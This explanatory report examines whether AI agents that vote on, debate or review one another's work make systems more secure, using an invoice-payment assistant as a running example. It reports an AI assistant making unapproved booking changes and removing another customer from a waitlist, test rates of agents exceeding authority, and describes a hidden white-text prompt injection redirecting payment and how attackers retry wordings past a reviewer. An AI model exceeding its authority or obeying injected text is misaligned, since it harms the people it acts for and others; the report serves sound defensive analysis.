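# Whether AI agents that check one another make AI systems more secure and fault tolerant

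## What an oversight layer is and what it is asked to do

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, requests an action, reads the result and plans again. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) similarly defines an agent as software that uses such a model "to plan and execute self-directed actions to achieve human-specified goals". A tool call is a request that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a request to open a mailbox or send money. Because an agent can make tool calls, its mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them, unlike a chatbot's bad answers.

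A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or results while working on a task. A company can end up with one without planning to, as each department automates its own work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give the example of hiring a new employee, where a human resources agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that provides access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. They warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, partly because one agent builds on another's mistakes.

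A common response is to add an oversight layer, which is any agent or program whose job is to check, trace, correct or block the work of other agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to have a secondary agent validate new tasks against policy before they run. It also advises that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both several agents and a human approve high-stakes ones. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so it does not seem to treat approval by other agents as a reason to give agents riskier or more sensitive work.

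### An assistant that handles invoices

Suppose a small company gives an assistant access to the mailbox where its suppliers send their bills. The office manager types requests to it, such as for a list of the invoices due this week. The assistant is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. It cannot move money itself, so it sends a message to a finance sub-agent (an agent that receives part of a task from another agent). The finance sub-agent holds the credentials for the company's bank account and makes the payment with a tool call.

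Reid and colleagues list invoice processing among the ordinary uses of such agents and describe this hub-and-spoke layout as a standard one. A weakness they note is that the agents at the spokes generally do not see the whole task. Here, the finance sub-agent receives a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, but it does not see the email they came from or the manager's request.

The company could add oversight at several points. It could have three agents read the same invoice and accept the amount on which at least two agree. A critic agent could review the result and point out that this supplier's earlier bills were a tenth of the size. The orchestrator could compare what the finance sub-agent reports having paid with what it was supposed to pay. A monitor could read the trace, which is the stored record of messages, tool calls and results, either during the work or after a supplier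 complains. A reviewer agent, which is a separate model call made before an action runs, could approve or block the proposed payment just before the money leaves. A few lines of ordinary software could also refuse any payment above £5,000, or to an account missing from the list of approved suppliers. Such software is an enforcement point, and text in an email cannot override its rules.

Most of these layers are language models that read text, so they can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents they check, and the same text can mislead both.

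### Three ways for a payment to go wrong

The assistant misreads a poorly scanned invoice for £1,480 as £14,800. This is a problem of fault tolerance. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, supplies the standard vocabulary. Put simply, a fault is a defect in a part and a failure is a wrong result from the whole system. An error comes between the two and is the piece of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. The assistant's weakness with bad scans is the fault, the figure of £14,800 in its notes is the error, and paying the supplier ten times what the company owes is the failure. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present. If two other readers see £1,480 and outvote the assistant, the weakness with scans remains but the supplier gets the right sum.

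Without such a check, the wrong figure would probably spread from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent typically accepts a flawed input from another agent as a valid premise, where a human colleague might question it. Extra readers help less when the same cause misleads them all, which is called a common-cause failure. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) predicts this failure even among diverse agents if they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

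Now suppose the scan is perfect, but a fraudster has added a line to the email in white text on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and the finance director has approved immediate payment to the new account. If the assistant obeys, the company has suffered a prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar attack, in which a phishing email causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. This is a security failure. Every agent may have read the text correctly, so three readers could all agree on the fraudster's account number.

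In the remaining case, the system makes a payment that nobody authorised. The manager asks which invoices are due this week. One is a genuine bill for £1,480 from a genuine supplier. The assistant reads it correctly, infers that a bill that is due should be paid, and passes it to the finance sub-agent, which sends the right amount to the right account. The manager had been holding that payment back because half the goods arrived broken. Rereading the invoice would not have revealed that the payment was unauthorised.

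Something close to this has already happened. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that the removal achieved the task in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and that the agent could not undo it. The directorate classed the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. The incident also raises a question of permission, because the user presumably had no authority to approve removing another customer from the list.

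Engineers often count authorisation as part of security. Avižienis and colleagues, for example, define security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, where availability covers only authorised actions and integrity means the absence of unauthorised alterations. This definition assumes that somebody has already decided which actions are authorised. That is usually a fair assumption for a conventional payroll program, which makes the payments its owners set it up to make. But an agent chooses its own steps, and each one can raise the question of whether anybody permitted it.

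Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may do the particular thing requested. The principal is the person, organisation or agent whose authority an action draws on. When the bank accepts the finance sub-agent's credentials, it authenticates the sub-agent but learns nothing about what the manager wanted. Even authentication can go wrong if people lend agents their own credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, calls this a common way of giving agents access and warns that it lets an agent impersonate its user.

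The Australian-led guidance describes a scenario in which authentication alone does not help. An organisation gives an update agent broad write access to install software patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover the deletion, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its valid permissions for someone who lacks them.

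Test results support the separation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks, adding hazards one at a time.

Averaged over the models, agents exceeded their authority in 43.1% of runs with an authority hazard, followed an injected instruction in 11.1% of runs that contained one, and mishandled the fault in 49.7% of runs with a fault. In single-hazard runs, each kind of failure appeared only when its own hazard was present. These rates don't show which hazard is most dangerous, because each depends on how hard the testers made that hazard. Agents that mishandled a fault often repeated an action without checking whether the first attempt had worked. Of the runs with a mishandled fault, 41.3% produced a duplicate effect, which for the invoice assistant could mean paying a supplier twice. Testing each hazard alone can also miss failures, since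 18.9% of those the testers flagged when they combined hazards had not occurred in any of the matching single-hazard runs.

Designers have not given the three goals equal attention. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 106 papers, gathered largely through searches that ended in November 2024. Of these, 97 considered whether the system's results were correct, 24 fault tolerance and 10 security. Its scheme covers permission only in terms of who may read or alter data. The sample is old by the field's standards and covers only software engineering, so it is a poor guide to current practice. But it suggests that many multi-agent designs began as ways to get better answers, and that claims about security came later.

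### Measuring a checker

A reviewer agent can make two kinds of error. Avižienis and colleagues describe both for detectors in general, which may raise a false alarm or stay silent when something has failed. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it approves, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Either rate means little alone, because a reviewer can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-block rate of zero by approving everything.

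The rates also don't reflect how rare bad payments are. Suppose the finance sub-agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 should not go out, and the reviewer has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. The reviewer stops 18 of the 20 bad payments and lets 2 through. It also stops 49 of the 980 good ones. So only about one in four of the 67 payments it blocks is bad.

If those 67 all go to the office manager, who finds that most are fine, the manager may start approving them unread. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to the way attackers send login prompts to a phone until the owner taps "approve". A high false-block rate can therefore weaken the human check behind the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate does not measure that effect.

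### Bad luck and deliberate attack

The company can estimate how often the assistant misreads amounts by running it on two thousand old invoices and counting the mistakes. The measured rate should apply reasonably well to future invoices, because next month's scans will probably resemble last month's and improving the assistant will not make them harder to read.

An attacker's emails offer no such assurance. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts ordinary engineering, where things go wrong by chance, with the design of security protocols, where the engineer in effect programs a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In one of their cases, a British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied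 the PIN to the account number, so a criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote other people's account numbers onto his own card and withdrew their money with his own PIN, without breaking the encryption. The bank could have monitored any number of honest withdrawals without finding the flaw.

The same difficulty affects a reviewer's miss rate. If each hostile email has an independent 10% chance of getting past the reviewer that misses 10% of bad payments, the attacker has about a 52% chance of at least one success after seven emails (1 − 0.9⁷) and about an 88% chance after twenty. Assuming independence favors the reviewer, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it again. The miss rate for that wording may be close to 100%, even if the average in testing was 10%.

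Adding more checkers does not automatically solve this. *A Critical Analysis of Models for Fault-Tolerant and Secure* explains that redundancy can control independent faults but not strongly dependent ones, and that copying a software component may copy a malicious fault along with it. Three readers built on the same model may well all follow the same hidden line. *Schneider on Security* adds that even Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods for withstanding components that behave arbitrarily or maliciously, should not be assumed to suffice against attack. It also notes that there is no authoritative data on successful attacks, partly because some victims cannot reveal what happened.

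Evidence about security therefore can't come from average performance on ordinary work. Testers can instead play an attacker who knows the defence and keeps adjusting to it, or a designer can argue that a limit holds whatever the email contains. The rule about approved accounts is such a limit, as long as nobody can use an email to add an account to the list.

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing the correct answers, and for authorisation these are often not written down. An invoice shows whether an amount was misread, and a tester who plants an instruction knows which line is hostile. Whether a payment was authorised depends on what the manager said, what the company allows the manager to approve, and whether either of those reached the finance sub-agent in a form it could check. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings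 in a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask the public, among other things, how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle authority that one party delegates to another.

An oversight layer should therefore be judged on two things. The first is whether it catches more faults and attacks than a single agent would, and how much good work it blocks in doing so. The second is whether it settles who may permit an action, how that permission reaches the agent that acts, and what keeps the agent within it. The second matters even when the checks are accurate, because three readers, a critic and a reviewer can all correctly agree that the company owes £1,480 when the manager has not yet approved the payment.

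## Several agents answering the same task: voting and shared errors

The simplest way to check an agent is to give several agents the same task and keep the answer most of them give, as with the three invoice readers. Hardware engineers used the three-way version, called triple modular redundancy, long before language models existed. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites a 1962 paper by Lyons and Vanderkulk on how it could make computers more reliable.

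### Why two out of three should help

Suppose each reader gets an invoice wrong with probability p, independently of the others. All three readers are wrong with probability p³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the reader that is right. The vote fails in either case, so its failure probability is p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³. If each reader gets one invoice in ten wrong, the vote fails on 2.8% of invoices.

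Voting only helps if each reader is right more often than not. If each reader is wrong 50% of the time, the vote also fails half the time, and if each is wrong 60% of the time, it fails about 65% of the time. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty.

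For invoices, the 2.8% slightly overstates the chance of a wrong payment. Two wrong readers cause a wrong payment only if they read the same amount. If one reads £14,800 and another £1,430, no amount has a majority, and the software can hold the payment and ask the office manager. The risk therefore depends on both how often readers are wrong and how often the wrong ones agree.

### A shared cause and a fallible vote

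*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) drops the textbook formula's assumptions that the agents fail independently and that the step combining their answers never fails.

To handle the first, they borrow a method from industrial safety engineering. It splits each agent's failure probability into a shared part, which defeats all the agents at once, and a residual part, which affects each agent separately. Suppose that half of each reader's 10% failure probability comes from a shared cause, such as a smudge over the decimal point. The shared cause then makes the vote fail 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each reader must fail with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, to bring its total to 10%. By the two-out-of-three formula, the vote fails in about 0.8% of those cases. Its total failure probability is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%,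 which is twice the figure for independent readers.

Extra readers barely help at this point. Five readers would bring the figure down to about 5.1%, and no number of readers would bring it below 5%.

The combining rule, which turns several answers into one, can fail too. A script might treat "£1,480" and "1480.00 GBP" as different amounts, or another language model might miscount the answers. If the rule fails 1% of the time, the total error rate becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.058, or about 6.7%. Every answer passes through this rule, so Tunctürk and colleagues treat it as a single point of failure. Adding more agents can't make the system more reliable than its combining rule. With both corrections, the vote removes about a third of the errors, rather than the almost three-quarters it seemed to remove.

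The 50% share is an illustration, and the true share depends on what the agents have in common. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that agents built on different models often have the same prompt template, the same source of evidence and overlapping training data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* focuses on evidence, such as a corrupted search index or a faulty tool that every agent calls. If the scanner drops a digit, three models from three companies can all read the scan correctly and still report the wrong number.

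The same work explains why Byzantine fault tolerance does not remove this problem. Those protocols give guarantees as long as no more than a set number of participants misbehave. But participants that follow the protocol faithfully can still agree on something false that they all took from one bad source. (Agents that send false messages on purpose are a further problem, and how far the damage spreads depends on how the team is arranged.)

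### Three models reading chemical safety records

Tunctürk and colleagues tested their method on a pipeline that takes a chemical substance and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent finds the substance's page, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the hazard codes from the images. They replaced the third agent with three models that read the same images separately. These were GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind organisations run on their own machines. A voter then kept each code that a majority of the models reported. An answer counted as correct only if its whole set of codes matched the agency's record.

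The team ran each of nine substances ten times through each model, for a total of 270 calls, and discarded three because of server errors. For each failure probability, the table gives the range of estimates under different starting assumptions when substances with several hazard statements make up 80% of use. The ranges don't include the uncertainty from testing so few substances.

| Configuration | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
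|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the models' separate results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote did far better than Qwen and better than Gemini, and it corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. But GPT-5-mini never failed, so using that model alone would have worked at least as well.

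The vote did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. All the failures came from the seven substances with several hazard statements. On those, Gemini failed in about 10% of runs and Qwen in about 43%. If they fail independently, both fail in about 4.3% of runs, and GPT-5-mini's correct answer is then outvoted two to one. At those rates, the vote would have improved on GPT-5-mini only if GPT-5-mini had failed in nearly 8% of runs or more.

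This calculation can overstate the danger, because the models vote on each code separately. If one model omits the first code and another omits the second, each code still gets two votes. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, although we would expect about three such runs if their failures were independent. That isn't much evidence that they have different weaknesses, because Gemini failed on only one substance and Qwen on three, and by chance alone Gemini's substance would differ from all of Qwen's more than half the time.

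The one failed vote occurred in a run on acetone, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The voter then required the two remaining models to agree, but they disagreed because Qwen had left out a code. The researchers' failure model did not include this fallback, although it was part of the combining rule.

They also varied the assumptions behind the prediction. When they raised the voter's failure rate from 0.1% to 5%, the predicted range rose to 8.3–10.8%, which is no clear improvement on Gemini alone. Shared causes made less difference. Even when they assumed that all of GPT-5-mini's failures came from a cause that also made the other two models fail, the top of the range rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. I would not expect shared causes to matter so little elsewhere.

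The method sets the shared part to a fraction of the best model's failure rate, which was close to zero here. It doesn't account for causes that mislead the two weaker models but not the strongest.

The sample is too small to rank the vote against GPT-5-mini. Ten runs on one substance are not independent tests, so the researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted each substance once, the range widened to 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the predicted vote. The agency's classifications are also public, so some of the models' answers may have come from training data instead of the page. Every model received a saved copy of the right page, so the test left out mistakes by the agent that finds the page, which would have misled all three models at once.

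### How many votes a panel is worth

Larger studies directly measure how much models' errors overlap. They usually report the correlation φ (phi) between two models' records of right and wrong answers. φ is 0 when the models fail together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions.

We can convert a panel's average φ into a number of effective votes. Suppose each of k judges is right with probability p and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the judges are independent, the variance of their average score is p(1 − p)/k. For correlated judges, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The number of effective votes is the size of an independent panel with the same variance, which is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). This formula comes from Leslie Kish's work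 on survey sampling.

For nine judges with an average φ of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or about 4.13, so the panel is worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding judges hardly changes this, because the formula levels off at 1/φ, and a hundred such judges would be worth about 2.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B.

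Kohli then simulated judges with the same error patterns that made their mistakes independently. Their vote was right about 94% of the time. Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone, so the simulation accounted for difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap, although the questions people disagree on are not always the ones that are hard for models.

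Unanimous answers were wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had made errors independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or about 9%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On three other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

Kohli tried several fixes. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. The judges did not see one another's answers, so these results do not cover debate after a first vote.

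Other panels gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on similar tasks. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, found an extreme case in which the correlation was 0.96 and three calls were worth 1.03 votes. The majority of the three was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single call, whereas a majority of three independent calls would have been right 64.9% of the time.

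The count of effective votes depends only on how pairs of models err, so it can be the same for two panels whose majorities are wrong at very different rates. Suppose two companies each use three readers on four equally common kinds of invoice. At the first company, all three readers get the first kind right, and a different pair misreads each of the other kinds. At the second, all three misread the first kind, and a different one misreads each of the other kinds. At both companies, each reader is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. The formula therefore gives both panels three effective votes, but the majority is wrong on three-quarters of invoices at the first company and on one-quarter at the second.

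The exact failure rate of a three-way vote also depends on how often all three members fail at once. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) uses an identity equivalent to setting the failure rate to 3D − 2F, where D is the average rate at which two members fail together and F is the rate at which all three do. If the members fail independently, each at rate p, then D is p² and F is p³, which gives the textbook formula 3p² − 2p³.

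In a large pool of models, the share of problems that all of them get wrong limits how accurate voting can be, because a vote can only return an answer that some model gave. Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2%.

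Chen tested models on a set of 79 graduate-level science questions. When the models chose from a list of options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly. Reading an amount from an invoice is more like answering without options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every agent on a panel would misread an invoice.

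### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used records from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, such pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but agreement this frequent still contradicts the idea that wrong votes will scatter across the options.

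Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even from different developers. This is a problem for people building a panel, who would naturally choose the most accurate model from each company. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more closely correlated than those of the two OpenAI models.

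Shared errors also distort a model's grading of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

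Choosing different models would not have prevented some of these failures. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the prompt did not include, and others depended on court rulings too recent to be in the models' training data. Manrique and colleagues also found one question with a faulty answer option.

### When a vote is still worth having

Comparing a vote with its best member is a demanding test, because somebody has to know which member is best, and Kohli notes that finding out requires correct answers to score the judges against. In the Colombian test, the vote scored 0.843, almost ten points above the average of about 0.746 expected from picking one of the 15 models at random. It beat 11 of them. Kohli also interprets earlier work by Verga and colleagues (2024), which favoured panels of smaller models over a single large judge, to mean that a panel can beat the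 average judge and still lose to the best one.

Voting rarely beats the best member, even in small groups. Kim formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the group's strongest member in 9.95% of groups on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, in 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. Kim used the same answers to identify the strongest member and to score the vote, which gives that member some advantage.

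Voting does protect against a bad choice, but agents answering the same task can make the same errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately. The programmers' errors coincided more often than would be expected by chance, so shared mistakes are not unique to language models. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, even when they were written in different programming languages and with different coding tools.

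Even so, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. More than half of the individual programs had no failures, so voting could not improve on them.

How much this matters to a company depends on whether it can test its agents first. The invoice company can score each reader on its old bills and use the best one, and it would need much the same data to show that a vote was working. The case for voting is stronger when nobody can score the answers in advance, or when models and documents change so often that the best reader may change from month to month.

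A panel can also use disagreement to decide when to ask a person. In Kohli's test, the vote was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the others, so disagreement was a useful warning. Shared errors make this warning less reliable. If three readers with 10% error rates err independently, they split, with some right and some wrong, on about 27% of invoices, and all three are wrong on only 0.1%. If half of each reader's errors are shared, they split on about 14% and are all wrong on 5%. The office manager then receives about half as many queries, which makes the system look more dependable, but all three readers are wrong about fifty times as often.

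### What real diversity would require

Using models from different companies or giving them different instructions is not enough to prevent shared errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested giving each voter its own reasoning strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not fix the correlated errors.

For a vote to help, the models need to be about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen found that votes among three models scored an average of ten points below the best of the three on a set of hard questions, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy, a vote among different models beat a vote among repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. That advantage was smaller on another set of questions where the models' errors were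 more alike.

Measuring judges' errors can lead to a more accurate panel than picking the top scorers. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them, swapping judges ranked between first and sixth for judges ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the displaced judges had largely duplicated one another. Finding the replacements required the correct labels, so the method would not help a company that has none.

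Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to predict which models will fail together without using labels. They compress two models' replies to the same prompt both together and separately, because replies that share more structure compress better together. They then correct for what length and character frequencies alone would explain. They applied this method to 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. Pairs whose replies differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten unrelated tests, though the association was modest. Five-model panels chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under a majority vote than panels of similar ability.

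These gains are small compared with the gap Kohli measured. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective votes of nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5, closing roughly half of that gap. None of the methods above has come close to this for such a panel.

Agents that use different models also still read the same evidence. For the invoice company, giving the agents separate evidence may help more than using another model. One agent could read the scanned bill while a second works out the amount due from the purchase order and the delivery record. A smudge on the scan would then affect only one of them, and so would a fraudulent email if the sender cannot alter the company's own records.

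## Agents that debate or criticise one another's answers

The readers in a plain vote never see one another's work, so if one notices that £14,800 is ten times the supplier's usual bill, the other two cannot take that into account. Debate lets agents read one another's answers and change their own before the vote.

### How a debate works

Suppose the three invoice readers debate the amount on a bill. Each first reads the scan separately and writes an amount with its reasons. Software then shows all three answers to every reader and prompts each for a revised answer, which completes one round. After a set number of rounds, the software counts the latest answers and keeps the most common one.

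Debate between models began as a game in which two agents argue and a human judges, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). The version described here usually has no judge, so the agents get no outside ruling on who is right.

### Why beliefs may not improve on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with three counts for the correct answer, £1,480, and two for £14,800 answers correctly with probability 3/5. (Formally, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts, then draws its answer from those probabilities.) When the agent sees the group's answers, including its own, it adds one count for each.

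If all three readers start with those counts, each has eight counts after one round, and its belief depends on how many of the three first answers were right.

| Right first answers | Probability | Each reader's new belief in £1,480 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, the same as before the round. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Any one debate can raise or lower the belief in the right answer, but more rounds do not raise it on average.

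In this example, the exchange slightly lowers the accuracy of the majority vote, from 64.8% to 64.2%. All three readers have updated on the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. Copies of one model satisfy this if they start with the same counts and all see one another's answers. The counting rule also assumes, more questionably, that every answer has the same influence however good the reasons behind it. An agent that can tell a sound argument from a poor one would not update this way.

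### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues also tested debate among five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. They varied the number of rounds and who saw whose answers, giving nine kinds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best kind of debate 73.8% and a plain vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

The results behind these averages differ between tasks. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over the best debate came from two sets of mathematics problems. On the other five sets, the debate led by an average of 1.3 points. With Llama, the vote led by about 1.5 points on those five.

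The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. The results on simple arithmetic fit less well. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote without debate was right 99% of the time. After two rounds of debate in which every agent saw every answer, the vote was right only 76% of the time. If debate only made the agents agree, the final vote should have been about as accurate as a single agent. The debate seems to have drawn agents away from correct answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites earlier work describing how an agent can give up a right answer to join a wrong consensus.

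Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could gain by freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was right. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83%, but this method requires the answer key. They then tried using the majority answer in place of the key. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions were more accurate than ordinary debate on average, but less accurate than the plain vote.

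### Paying for more answers instead

Debate also uses more computation. Five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds make 15 model calls, while a vote among them needs five. A gain over a single agent or a small vote might therefore come from the extra computation.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting, using 23 small models. In each debate, three agents made nine calls over three rounds, and the vote was among nine separate answers from the same model. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. It had no advantage over the nine-answer vote, which won by 2.3 points on a test of common sense.

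During the exchange, agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than right answers to wrong ones. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But using the same number of model calls to generate separate answers worked at least as well as the exchange.

Other comparisons with equal budgets have had mixed results. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs given the same number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). In another study, debate led voting by 1.3 points, which was within the margin of uncertainty. In that study, every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model also did worse than one call to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*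 (2026) notes that which method performs best can depend on the size of the budget.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Several research teams have looked for conditions that let agents keep the wins and avoid the losses.

### Starting with different answers

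If all three readers start with £14,800, they have nothing to debate. To avoid this problem, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers from a model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* and started the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions on which at least one starting answer was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

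Final accuracy rose much less. Averaged over the eight reported columns of results, this debate method beat a plain vote by about 1.2 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. The comparison also favours debate, because it chose from ten answers while the vote used five. In ordinary debates, the correlation between varied starting answers and a gain from debating was statistically significant but tiny (0.07 and 0.02).

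A right answer among the five starting answers helps only if the group ends up choosing it. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong. Debate raises accuracy when it corrects those votes or finds right answers that no agent had at first, and lowers it when it replaces answers that the vote already had right with wrong ones.

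For example, the initial vote of one of their four-agent teams, built from Qwen3-4B, was right on 72.3% of questions, with 11.7 points of headroom. Debate recovered 5.3 of those points, added 0.7 from new answers and lost 2.0 through damage. This raised the score by 4.0 points to 76.3%.

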